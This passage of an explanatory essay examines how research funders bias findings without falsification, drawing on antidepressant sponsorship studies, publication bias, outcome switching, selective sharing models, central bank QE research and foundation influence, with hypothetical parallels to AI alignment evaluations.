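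Companies also tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life. This could matter if some drugs win approval after lucky early results and then look worse in later trials. Controlling for time since approval reduces the effect to 0.14, and using only trials published after approval gives 0.15. Adding controls for the trial's size, length and dose, along with the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate, gives 0.16.

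Oostrom estimated that these characteristics by themselves would predict only 4 percent of the actual effect, but the interval ran from −38 to 45 percent, so trial design could still matter a lot. Weighting arms by their number of patients lowers the effect to 0.10, which suggests that it is stronger in small trials.

If funding causes the effect, it should be largest where two companies with opposite interests test the same pair. Oostrom estimated an effect of 0.25 in pairs where every trial had industry funding, and 0.16 in pairs that included at least one trial without it. This fits the prediction, but the intervals overlap, so the support is only mild.

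### What "about half" refers to

Press accounts make different claims about the size of the effect. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reports that sponsored trials found a drug "to be 49 percent more effective". Mad in America's *Industry Funding Biases Antidepressant Efficacy Findings* quotes Oostrom as saying that funding can explain "almost half of the relative efficacy" of a drug. If a drug's lead is 100 without sponsorship and 149 with it, funding accounts for 49 of the 149, which is about a third, not almost half.

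Both versions come from dividing 0.17 by 0.35, the average lead across all arms. The result is a share of the drug's lead over its comparator, not of the patients' improvement. In the sponsored trials of paroxetine against placebo, for example, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31 percent on placebo, so the sponsorship effect is a share of that 16-point lead.

Even "half of the lead" seems too strong. The average of 0.35 includes the placebos and weaker drugs that serve as the yardstick, and these score zero by construction. In comparisons with placebo, half of the arms are placebos and the average is 0.49, so the drugs themselves must have led by about 0.98. The sponsorship effect in these comparisons was 0.27, which is 55 percent of 0.49 but only about 28 percent of 0.98. Oostrom writes that removing the effect would cut a sponsored drug's lead by about 50 percent,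 but a quarter looks closer for the average drug against placebo. (Her raw averages do show the lead falling from 17 points to 8 without sponsorship, but only eight unsponsored drug arms stand behind the lower figure.)

### Unpublished trials

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with welcome results to be published more often than others. Oostrom tested for it using data that included 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, those with better results were clearly more likely to be published. Among unsponsored arms, the relationship was about a fifth as strong and not statistically significant.

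She then estimated how the sponsorship effect would change if every trial were visible. Adding the 77 trials to the published ones reduced the effect by about 20 percent. But many more trials must be missing, because only 23 percent of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010 had results in her data. If each of the 77 represents four such trials, the effect falls by about half. If the whole sample is only a quarter of the trials that were run, it falls by about 90 percent.

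The 90 percent figure is a rough calculation. Oostrom counted each of the 77 available unpublished trials 19 times, which assumes that the unseen trials resemble them. In those 77, sponsored drugs did worse than the same drugs without sponsorship, so adding enough copies will always eliminate the sponsorship effect. Publication bias probably explains a large part of the gap, but how large depends on trials that nobody outside the companies can examine.

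If publication bias is the main cause, making trials harder to hide should shrink the gap. Preregistration means publicly filing a study's question, outcomes and analysis before anyone sees the data. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless investigators had registered them before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop. It was roughly zero in preregistered trials and 0.19 in the others, but that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

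Oostrom doesn't credit preregistration with the whole decline, because a 2007 US law also required companies to report results and attitudes towards openness were shifting. Part of the decline may also have come before the rule, since leaving out trials from before 1991 lowers the overall effect from 0.17 to 0.10. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* used a different method and also found an improvement, with journals exaggerating the benefit of newer antidepressants about half as much as that of older ones.

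### Which explanations survive

Oostrom's design compares each drug with itself under different funders, so the difference can't arise only because companies choose to fund better drugs. The design also rules out the choice of rival drug as an explanation and removes most of the concern about timing. Larger trials don't explain the effect either, at least judging by the recorded characteristics.

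Differences that nobody recorded could still explain some of the gap. Companies might monitor patients more closely, for example, or enrol people who are more willing to keep taking the drug. Sponsorship wasn't randomly assigned, and only 54 of the 509 published trials had no sponsored arm. Even so, it is reasonable to think that funding causes much of the gap in the published results for antidepressants.

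If publication bias explains nearly all of the difference, the individual trials need not have been biased. A disinterested funder who ran any one of the published trials would have got about the same result, but would also have published more of the trials with disappointing results. The sponsorship bias is then in the published literature as a whole, and a reader can't find it by examining one paper.

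### Do psychiatric drugs tell us about other fields?

Oostrom suggests that the effect could be larger outside psychiatry, because it is hard to predict who will respond to a psychiatric drug and so a company may struggle to design a trial that favors its own. But it could also be smaller, because clinicians score psychiatric outcomes on a subjective scale, which leaves more room for influence than a laboratory test does. Within psychiatry, the effect was 0.22 for antidepressants and 0.09 for antipsychotics, and the second figure is statistically compatible with zero. Heres and colleagues found that 90 percent of antipsychotic comparisons favored the sponsor's drug, which may mean that the abstracts were more slanted than the data.

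*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry funding and the size of the benefit in heart disease trials (a ratio of 1.01). But 88 percent of its trials had industry funding, so it could easily have missed an association. The cancer trials and the animal studies of statins also show that the gap between industry-funded and other studies can disappear or even reverse.

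The effect may depend on how much money is at stake. Oostrom found that it was larger for drugs early in their class, and perhaps for drugs with more prescriptions, though the second relationship just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.17 figure shouldn't be applied to nutrition, tobacco or AI alignment. To repeat the test in alignment, several funders with different stakes would have to pay for the same evaluation of the same model, and someone would have to know about any unreported evaluations.

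### Is suspicion of industry funding itself a bias?

Defenders of industry research can argue that readers should judge a study by its methods, and that marking it down for its funder is prejudice. If two trials have the same design and data, readers learn nothing more from knowing who paid. Marking down industry trials may also penalize the better ones. Heres and colleagues found that results favored the sponsor in 27 of 30 cases, but still wrote that industry trials often had better methods than independent ones. The nine independent trials in their review had between nine and 113 patients per group, and such trials are often too small to detect a real difference. The reviewers also thought that most of the possible biases they found were subtle and didn't reflect an intention to mislead.

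Funding proves nothing about a particular trial, and independent trials have their own problems. But judging trials only by their methods assumes that readers can see everything relevant in the paper. In Oostrom's data, the recorded features of the trials explained almost none of the sponsorship effect, while unpublished trials may explain most of it. Someone who judged every published antidepressant trial only by its methods would still have overestimated how well the sponsored drugs worked. For older trials, knowing who the funder was helps readers judge the results.

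The defenders have a better case for recent trials. The effect is about 0.07 after 2005 and roughly zero among preregistered trials, so a fully reported, preregistered company trial probably deserves less skepticism than one from 1990.

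## How can funding change findings when nobody falsifies anything?

Researchers make many choices that have no single correct answer, such as which question to ask, what to compare a treatment with, and which results to publish. A funder can influence these choices while every published number stays accurate. It can also leave the choices to researchers but fund those researchers whose usual methods give results it likes, or publicise honest studies that suit it.

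The documented cases below come mostly from medicine. The counterparts in alignment research are only possibilities, and whether any has happened is a separate question.

### Choosing the question

In 2018 Fabbri and colleagues searched three databases for studies of how companies influence the choice of research questions in any field, and found 36. A University of Sydney news release, *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), summarises them. Nineteen showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that it can sell. Seven used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies, and described the companies' efforts to build research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences. Researchers with industry funding tended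 to shift towards applied work with commercial uses.

In a separate study of research sponsored by food companies, Fabbri and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the projects concerned physical activity and only 10 percent concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review article. Only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and a Mars cocoa research centre, had disclosed enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not describe the food industry in general. They still show how accurate research could mislead people about obesity. Exercise is good for people, but a large literature on it can draw attention away from soda.

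Tobacco companies used the same approach. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts how a tobacco industry research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This true finding helped cigarette makers by giving them another cause of lung cancer to point to.

In alignment research, a developer could fund many tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests but few tests of whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. Every published result could be correct, and readers could still overestimate how much researchers had checked.

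### Choosing the comparison

A new drug looks better when a trial compares it with an old drug given at a bad dose. In *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2006), Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues looked at trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with haloperidol, an older one. The US label recommends 1 to 6 mg of haloperidol a day for moderately ill patients and 6 to 15 mg for severely ill ones. The average dose was above 6 mg in 46 of the 49 trials that reported it, and above 15 mg in 17 of them.

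High doses of haloperidol work no better than low ones, but they cause more side effects, especially movement problems, which can resemble the withdrawal and lack of expression seen in schizophrenia. An excessive dose can therefore make a newer drug look gentler and more effective when the two are compared.

*Atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia* (Geddes, Freemantle and colleagues, 2000) pooled 52 trials and found that the dose of the older drug explained why their results differed. When the haloperidol dose was 12 mg a day or less, the newer drugs were no more effective and their only advantage was causing modestly fewer movement problems. A later meta-analysis, however, found no consistent effect of the comparison drug's dose. Hugenholtz and colleagues didn't sort the trials they reviewed by funder, and they noted that doctors sometimes prescribe more than the recommended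 dose. So although the haloperidol trials show how a dose can bias a comparison, we can't conclude from them that sponsors chose the dose for that reason.

The sponsor's role is clearer in trials of fluconazole, an antifungal drug made by Pfizer. Johansen and Gotzsche had planned to combine trials comparing it with amphotericin B, an established drug, in cancer patients. *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (1999) reports that 79 percent of the patients were in trials that used oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly. Three large trials also combined the results for amphotericin B with those for nystatin, a drug that doesn't work in these patients. In an earlier conference abstract, *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*, the reviewers suspected undue industry influence because seven of the nine articles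 thanked Pfizer for its support.

In an alignment test, the closest equivalent to a dose is how hard testers try to make the model misbehave. A model that passes after an afternoon of attempts might fail after a month, or when testers can retrain it. A developer could also compare its new safety technique with an older one that nobody had tuned. A paper on either test could describe its settings accurately, and most readers still wouldn't know which settings were too easy.

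### Choosing the outcome and the analysis

A trial of a painkiller might measure average pain, worst pain, sleep and mood, each at several times. If the drug does nothing, each outcome has about a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Real outcomes are related to each other, so the true figure is usually lower. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can therefore report a success without falsifying any data.

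Lawsuits over gabapentin, another drug sold by Pfizer, made public the plans for 21 company-funded trials of unapproved uses, such as migraine and bipolar disorder. A summary in NEJM, the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that 12 of the trials had been published, and that in eight of those the main outcomes differed from the planned ones. The plans for the published trials listed 21 main outcomes in total. The articles left out six of these and reported four only as secondary outcomes. Of the 28 main outcomes in the articles, 12 were new.

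Pfizer denied misleading doctors and pointed out that the analysis grew out of a report written for litigation, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, also strongly disagreed with the use of their trial as an example. Still, the new outcomes are documented, whatever the reasons for them.

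It isn't clear that company trials are worse than others in this respect. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* found that investigators at German university medical centres changed the main outcome in the public registry in 47 percent of industry-sponsored trials and 14 percent of the others. But *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a study of 69 articles in which clear mismatches between registry and article were more common without industry sponsorship. Companies may just update the registry more diligently. In the German sample, the published results mentioned the change for only two of the 161 trials with a changed outcome.

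Alignment researchers could face the same choice with a single set of transcripts. They might report how often the model misbehaved on average, in the worst scenario, or after excluding runs that looked unrealistic. Each figure is defensible. If nobody wrote down the main measure beforehand, a hopeful evaluator could pick the most reassuring figure and sincerely believe it was the right one.

### Choosing what to publish

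Normally nobody can count unpublished trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes it possible for some drugs. Companies must register with the FDA any trial they intend to use in an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse it, and then submit the data. Turner and colleagues used these files in the original 2008 version of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They searched the journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which had 12,564 patients in total.

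| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94 percent), while the FDA saw 38 in 74 (51 percent). The drugs worked on average, but the average benefit was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files (0.41 against 0.31 on a standard scale). The unpublished trials found a small benefit of 0.15.

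In the 11 conflicting articles, the planned main outcome had shown no significant effect. Nine left it out, and two gave more prominence to something else. So the choice of outcome explains part of the difference, and publication explains the rest.

Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. All the trials came from companies seeking approval, so the researchers had no independent trials to compare them with. Oostrom did compare funders, and the estimates suggest that missing trials explain much of the difference in results between funders in psychiatry.

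A developer could run 100 evaluations of a model and release only the 60 that went well. Outsiders could repeat those 60 and get the same results. To discover that 40 were missing, they would need a list of every evaluation the developer had started.

### Choosing the words

Authors can also describe a disappointing result in a hopeful way. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018) followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 in the FDA study, from the regulator's files to the abstracts of the published articles. The FDA had considered 52 of the 105 negative or questionable.

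Of the 52 trials that failed to show a clear benefit, 27 never appeared in a journal. Ten more were reported as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped main and secondary ones. Another five articles reported the main result correctly, but their abstracts concluded that the treatment was effective. Only the remaining ten had abstracts that made the failure clear. They made up 13 percent of the 77 published articles, although half of all the trials had failed to show a clear benefit.

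Of the 42 failures that disappeared from view, 27 were not published, ten had their outcomes changed and five were obscured by wording. Wording mattered least here by this count, but it could matter more where the results are harder to summarise.

In alignment research, testers might carefully report that they found no deception in 5,000 attempts of certain kinds. An abstract could turn this into "the model is not deceptive", and a press release could turn that into "alignment is solved". The test data would be the same, but the claims would cover many more situations than the testers had tried.

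### Industrial selection

Every mechanism described so far requires someone to make a convenient choice about a particular study. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry money can bias a whole field even if nobody makes such a choice. They draw on the history of medicine and on a formal model. Their argument requires that scientists in the field use a variety of methods and that the field reward merit, so that productive scientists do better.

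Under those conditions, a company can find and fund scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes, without asking anyone to change anything. These scientists can then publish more, run larger studies and train more students, who often go on to use the same methods.

Weatherall and colleagues describe one of Holman and Bruner's cases, which concerns a class of heart drugs. Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, on the theory that this would prevent heart failure. The drugs were very successful at this, but researchers who later counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded the heartbeat studies but not the later ones. The researchers who measured heartbeats could have been entirely sincere, since many scientists rely on an early sign of a disease when the final outcome takes years to appear.

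An invented example shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose 100 labs study the same question and each reports one finding per round. Fifty use method A, which gives a welcome result 50 percent of the time, and 50 use method B, which gives one 20 percent of the time. Funders give grants to the labs with welcome results, and labs in the next round use each method in proportion to the grants its users received.

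In the first round, the method A labs produce 25 welcome findings and the method B labs produce ten. Method A therefore wins 25 of the 35 grants, or 71 percent, and 71 of the next 100 labs use it. In general, if s is the current share of labs using method A, the next share is:

0.5s / (0.5s + 0.2(1 − s))

| | Labs using method A | Findings that are welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 35% |
| After one round | 71% | 41% |
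| After two rounds | 86% | 46% |
| After three rounds | 94% | 48% |

Every lab reports honestly in every round, and the funder doesn't need to know that there are two methods. The example leaves open which method is more accurate. If method A is better, selection has improved the field only by luck, because grants would spread method A just as fast if it were worse.

The usual comparison of funders could miss this completely. By the third round, nearly all labs use method A. If the independently funded labs have adopted it too, they will report welcome results about as often as the industry-funded ones, and the risk ratio will be close to 1. A small measured gap can therefore mean either that funding had little effect or that its effect has spread to the independently funded labs as well.

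Holman and Bruner conclude that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. One plausible reason is that an independent funder who rewards productive scientists will often choose the ones industry has already made productive.

Even a disinterested funder might not help much. Suppose that, in the invented example, such a funder supplies half the grants and divides them according to how many labs currently use each method. Method A's share still reaches 78 percent after three rounds and keeps rising towards 100. If the funder always splits its grants equally between the two methods, method A's share levels off at two thirds. The funder has to support the unpopular method on purpose to limit the selection.

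Alignment researchers use many methods, and their field is small enough for a few funders to affect which ones survive. Developers could give model access, computing time or jobs to groups whose tests usually find models safe. A philanthropy worried about AI could instead fund groups whose tests usually find danger. Either funder might believe it was just supporting the best work.

### Sharing honest results selectively

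A sponsor may not need to pay for research. In 1954 the US tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, emphasising studies that favoured cigarettes and questioning those that didn't. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, and built a computer model to test whether it could work when every study is honest.

In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think B is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients each round. The scientists share results with their neighbours in a network and revise their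 beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The model also has policy makers, who start out doubting B, do no research, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every study and fabricates none, but passes on to the policy makers only the ones in which B did badly.

Misleading studies are common when samples are small. If B works 55 percent of the time and each study has ten patients, chance alone will make B succeed in fewer than half the patients in about 26 percent of studies. Twenty scientists testing B would give the propagandist about five misleading studies per round. In simulations with these numbers, the policy makers became more convinced that A was better, even as every scientist became more than 99 percent sure that B was better. The policy makers were harder to mislead when they heard from more of the scientists.

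Larger studies also protect policy makers. With 100 patients per study, about 13 percent of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would. But adding more scientists often made things worse if each policy maker still listened to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist then had more misleading studies to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues also tried a version in which the propagandist runs its own studies, with the same methods as everyone else, and publishes only the ones that favour A. The propagandist does best by making its studies as small as possible. One study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B, but a thousand studies of one patient each would include about 450 in which B failed, and the propagandist could publish only those. Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is cheaper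 and less risky than this, and often more effective, especially when the field is large and its studies are small.

The model shows that selective sharing can work, but the claim that it worked for tobacco depends on historical evidence. The model's policy makers are also rather naive. They treat each result from the propagandist as if it were randomly chosen, and they sometimes count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead policy makers. The researchers suggest that policy makers might do better by considering that someone may have filtered the evidence, but they didn't test this.

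Alignment studies with few scenarios or few runs would produce mixed results even if every researcher were honest. A developer could then promote independent papers in which its models behaved well, and a campaign group could promote those in which they behaved badly. Checking each paper for errors wouldn't help a legislator who received only one side's selection, because the papers might not contain any.

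## Do foundations and governments bias research too, and does it matter if they are few?

Foundations and governments can bias research too, though the evidence is thinner than for companies. Economists at central banks find the banks' policies more effective than academics do, and psychotherapy researchers tend to get better results for the therapy they believe in. Having few funders is a separate problem that mostly affects which questions researchers study and who is free to criticise the answers. How serious it is depends on how the funders choose their grants.

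### Central banks studying their own policy

Central banks are public bodies with no product to sell, but they have a reputation to protect. After the 2008 financial crisis, many turned to quantitative easing (QE), buying bonds and other assets on a large scale to raise output and prices. Central banks themselves produce much of the research on whether QE works.

Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, collected 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. They scaled each estimate to a programme worth 1 percent of GDP, so that larger programmes wouldn't automatically look more effective.

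| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Peak effect on output, mean (median) | 0.28% (0.18%) | 0.11% (0.10%) |
| Peak effect on prices, mean (median) | 0.24% (0.15%) | 0.05% (0.04%) |
| Found a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Found a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts. The gap was about the same among published papers alone, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the type of economic model each paper used.

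One possible reason is that economists want to be promoted. Fabo and colleagues ranked job titles on a six-point scale and looked at central bank authors' next career move after a paper came out. When the estimated peak effect on output was one standard deviation larger, the author's next move was better by about 0.6 of a rank, where a full rank is, for example, the step from Economist to Senior Economist. But this result comes from only 27 people and leaves out authors with no recorded job change within five years. When those authors were included, the link was no longer statistically significant. Careers also had no significant link to estimates of the effect on prices.

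The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, is an exception because its leaders publicly opposed QE. On average, its researchers estimated a peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points lower than academics did, while researchers at other euro area central banks estimated one 0.44 points higher. This is what we would expect if researchers lean towards their bosses' opinions, but it is very weak evidence because only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

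Managers have opportunities to influence the research. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey by Fabo and colleagues, nine said that management reviews every paper before release. Many research directors use these reviews to improve the work, so the survey doesn't show that the reviews distort it. The World Bank provides a clearer case. A study there found that aid payments were followed by jumps in the recipient countries' deposits in financial havens. The study passed internal review, but higher officials then blocked it, according to a report in The Economist that Fabo and colleagues cite. It came out in February 2020 after a long delay.

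Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, challenged the size of the gap. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and the sample included a paper they wrote together. They reran the comparison with statistical methods that give extreme estimates less weight. The gap in the peak effect on output fell from 0.16 percentage points to between 0.02 and 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in tone remained.

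In a reply also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) argued that the extreme estimates deserve full weight because they come from respected and often heavily cited papers. The ten papers with the largest peak effects on output all had at least one central bank author, and Weale and Wieladek's paper was in the top five. So the typical central bank paper may be only slightly more optimistic than the typical academic one, while the very optimistic papers nearly all come from central banks. This still matters because leading central bankers have cited these papers in speeches.

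None of this shows which group is closer to the truth. Economists who believe in government intervention may be more likely to join central banks, and academics may be too inclined to find that QE does nothing. Oostrom could compare the same two drugs under different sponsors, but nobody has run an equally clean test on central banks.

### Researchers who believe in a treatment

Researchers can also favour an answer without being paid to. Psychologists call a researcher's belief that one treatment is superior "researcher allegiance". Psychotherapy is a good place to look for the effects of such beliefs because most talking therapies have no manufacturer, although their developers can still gain money and status from a therapy's success.

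*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and their results. That correlation is moderate by the standards of psychology, and it means that about 7 percent of the variation in results (0.26 squared) goes along with allegiance. The size of the correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves believed in allegiance bias.

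*Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) examined 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which work about equally well for post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers' allegiance to a therapy still explained 12 percent of the variation in results. If researchers believed in a therapy only because it worked better, allegiance shouldn't predict the winner when neither therapy is better, so this is good evidence that allegiance affects results. The approach is similar to Oostrom's, with belief in place of sponsorship.

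Researchers' allegiance to a treatment can change a practical conclusion, as it did in mindfulness research. *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* covered 60 comparisons of mindfulness with other psychological treatments, involving 5,627 people. Mindfulness did slightly better overall, by 0.13 on a standard scale. In comparisons where the researchers had no allegiance or balanced allegiances, there was no evidence that it was better.

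*Response rates in patients with schizophrenia and positive symptoms receiving cognitive behavioural therapy* found a larger gap. About 51 percent of patients responded in studies whose authors had developed the therapy being tested, compared with 33 percent in other studies. Some of this difference may be real, since developers may be better at delivering their own therapy or training others to deliver it.

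The most recent evidence is weaker. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds. Allegiance made a significant difference for only two of five outcomes, and they concluded there was no clear evidence of an effect.

Their estimates for symptoms are less reassuring than that conclusion. In studies by researchers with an allegiance against humanistic therapy, the other therapies were ahead by 0.32 at the end of treatment and 0.37 at follow-up. In the remaining studies, they were ahead by only 0.13 and 0.16. The difference between the two groups of studies was almost the same at both times, but it was statistically significant only at follow-up. It seems more likely that the sample was too small to give a clear answer than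 that allegiance had no effect.

These studies measured the beliefs of researchers, not funders. A foundation with strong opinions could bias research without changing anyone's mind, by funding researchers who already agree with it. This would be a form of industrial selection, with a foundation in place of a company.

### Non-profit trials as the comparison group

Studies of industry funding usually treat non-profit trials as the neutral group. In 2006 Ridker and Torres reviewed 324 cardiovascular trials published in three leading medical journals between 2000 and mid-2005. HealthDay's *For-Profit Funding May Bias Clinical Trials* reports that 67 percent of the 137 trials with only for-profit funding favored the newer treatment, compared with 49 percent of the 104 with only non-profit funding. The risk ratio is 1.37, close to the Cochrane figures. For medical devices, MDedge reports that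 the newer treatment was favored in 82 percent of for-profit trials, 69 percent of jointly funded trials and 50 percent of non-profit trials, though there were only 38 device trials.

A success rate near 50 percent doesn't establish that the non-profit funders were neutral. A government that pays for medicines saves money if an old, cheap drug is as good as a new one. It might therefore fund trials in which the new drug is unlikely to do better, and some of the 18-point gap would then be due to public funders' choice of trials. There is no evidence that this happened here, but the comparison couldn't detect it.

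The American College of Cardiology's *Authors' Self-Declared Financial Conflicts of Interest Do Not Impact the Results of Major Cardiovascular Trials* (2013) reviewed 538 articles that disclosed their sponsors and found no such pattern. Results were favourable in 60.5 percent of articles whose authors declared a financial conflict and 59.5 percent of the others. The reviewers concluded that neither declared conflicts nor the source of funding seemed to affect outcomes. The gap in cardiology is therefore less certain than the 2006 figures suggest.

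### One foundation and the malaria field

A funder that pays for most of a field can cause problems even if it wants only the truth. The New York Times article *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reported on a memo from Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, to its director general, Margaret Chan. Kochi complained that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research risked stifling a diversity of views among scientists. He accepted that the money was crucial, but thought it could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences", including the end of the World Health Organization's role in making policy.

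The Gates Foundation's malaria funding was large for the field. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) reports that the foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, roughly $150 million a year. It puts average spending in the 1990s at $84 million a year, apparently from all funders combined.

Kochi complained that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because each one's funding was linked to that of others in the group. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* explains that this gave them a vested interest in protecting each other's work and made it hard to get an independent view of the science. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) adds that he feared for the quality of peer review. He did not claim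 that anyone had falsified results.

Peer review might suffer when one funder supports most of a field, even if it puts no pressure on anyone, because fewer reviewers are independent of it. Suppose a journal picks three reviewers at random from the field. If one funder supports 30 percent of the experts, the chance that at least one reviewer has no tie to it is 97 percent (1 − 0.3³). If it supports 80 percent, the chance falls to 49 percent.

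The Gates Foundation rejected Kochi's argument, and it could fairly say that malaria would have had less money without it. Its *Strategy Overview Malaria* (2011) says the foundation focuses on problems of the poor that "get too little attention and funding". A field may be narrower with one generous funder than with ten, but still much better off than with none.

It isn't clear whether the memo changed anything. The foundation's influence on the field's goals is easier to see. In 2007, when most of the global health community was cautious about aiming to eradicate malaria, Melinda Gates said that any lesser goal amounted to accepting the disease. According to Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*, her statement helped start a shift across the field, and eradication came to shape every aspect of malaria work.

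Research priorities changed too. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes interest in vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease without protecting the vaccinated person. Researchers also paid more attention to the form of malaria common in Asia and South America, which can hide in the body and return. These may well be good priorities. The changes show that one foundation could change which questions researchers study, but not that it made any of their answers wrong. Kochi's charge about peer review remains untested.

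### Why the best-looking projects can be the wrong choice

A dominant funder can also narrow a field by always backing the projects that look most promising. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2017) studies this with a computer simulation of an "epistemic landscape", a map in which each point is a possible research project and its height is the importance of what the project would discover. A central funding body decides which projects go ahead, and the simulation measures how many important truths the community finds.

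An early version of the model compared four ways to choose projects: picking those that really were the most important (possible only in a simulation), favouring past success, favouring past funding, and choosing at random. Using past records worked slightly better than choosing at random on small landscapes, but much worse on large ones. Avin likewise found that funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes.

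Random choice can do better than picking the best-looking projects, even though it funds many bad ones. An invented example, much simpler than Avin's model, shows how. Suppose a funder gives ten grants per round. Projects on familiar topics are worth 5 points each. Most unfamiliar topics are worth nothing, but one in ten is worth 20, so the average is 2. A funder that picks the best-looking projects will always choose familiar topics and get 50 points per round, or 500 over ten rounds.

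Now suppose the funder gives five of its ten grants by lottery to unfamiliar topics. In the first round it expects only 35 points (5 × 5 + 5 × 2). But each round it has a 41 percent chance of finding a 20-point topic, and it can then move the other five grants there and expect 110 points per round. Over ten rounds it expects about 918 points. The size of the landscape matters because the funder can only find better topics this way if some are still unfamiliar.

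A partly random system may therefore beat both extremes. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* describes Avin's work as showing that the scientific community is most productive when it combines peer review with a lottery. *Funding Science by Lottery* also supports randomness because the value of a project changes over time. Reviewers tend to prefer the familiar, so they may be slow to notice when something else has become more important. The paper's example is the discovery of the structure of DNA.

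Several funders with different hunches could provide the same variety without a lottery. If one favours laboratory work and another favours mathematical theory, both kinds get funded even if each funder backs only its favourite. A single funder has to create that variety on purpose. But the model is only a simulation, and it concerns how much researchers discover, not whether their findings are biased.

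There is also evidence that one large funder can encourage exploration if it has the right rules. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI is a large private funder that gives scientists time and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants had short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance for failure.

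HHMI presumably chose scientists who were already likely to do well, so comparing them directly with NIH-funded scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI ones and compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions. Some of this difference could still be due to HHMI's skill at spotting people who were about to do something new.

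This is a good argument against assuming that a big funder must make a field conformist. It doesn't show that having few funders is harmless, because scientists HHMI turned down could still apply to the NIH and other funders. The measures were also novelty and impact, which don't show whether HHMI scientists felt free to publish findings that HHMI would dislike.

### Interest, belief and share

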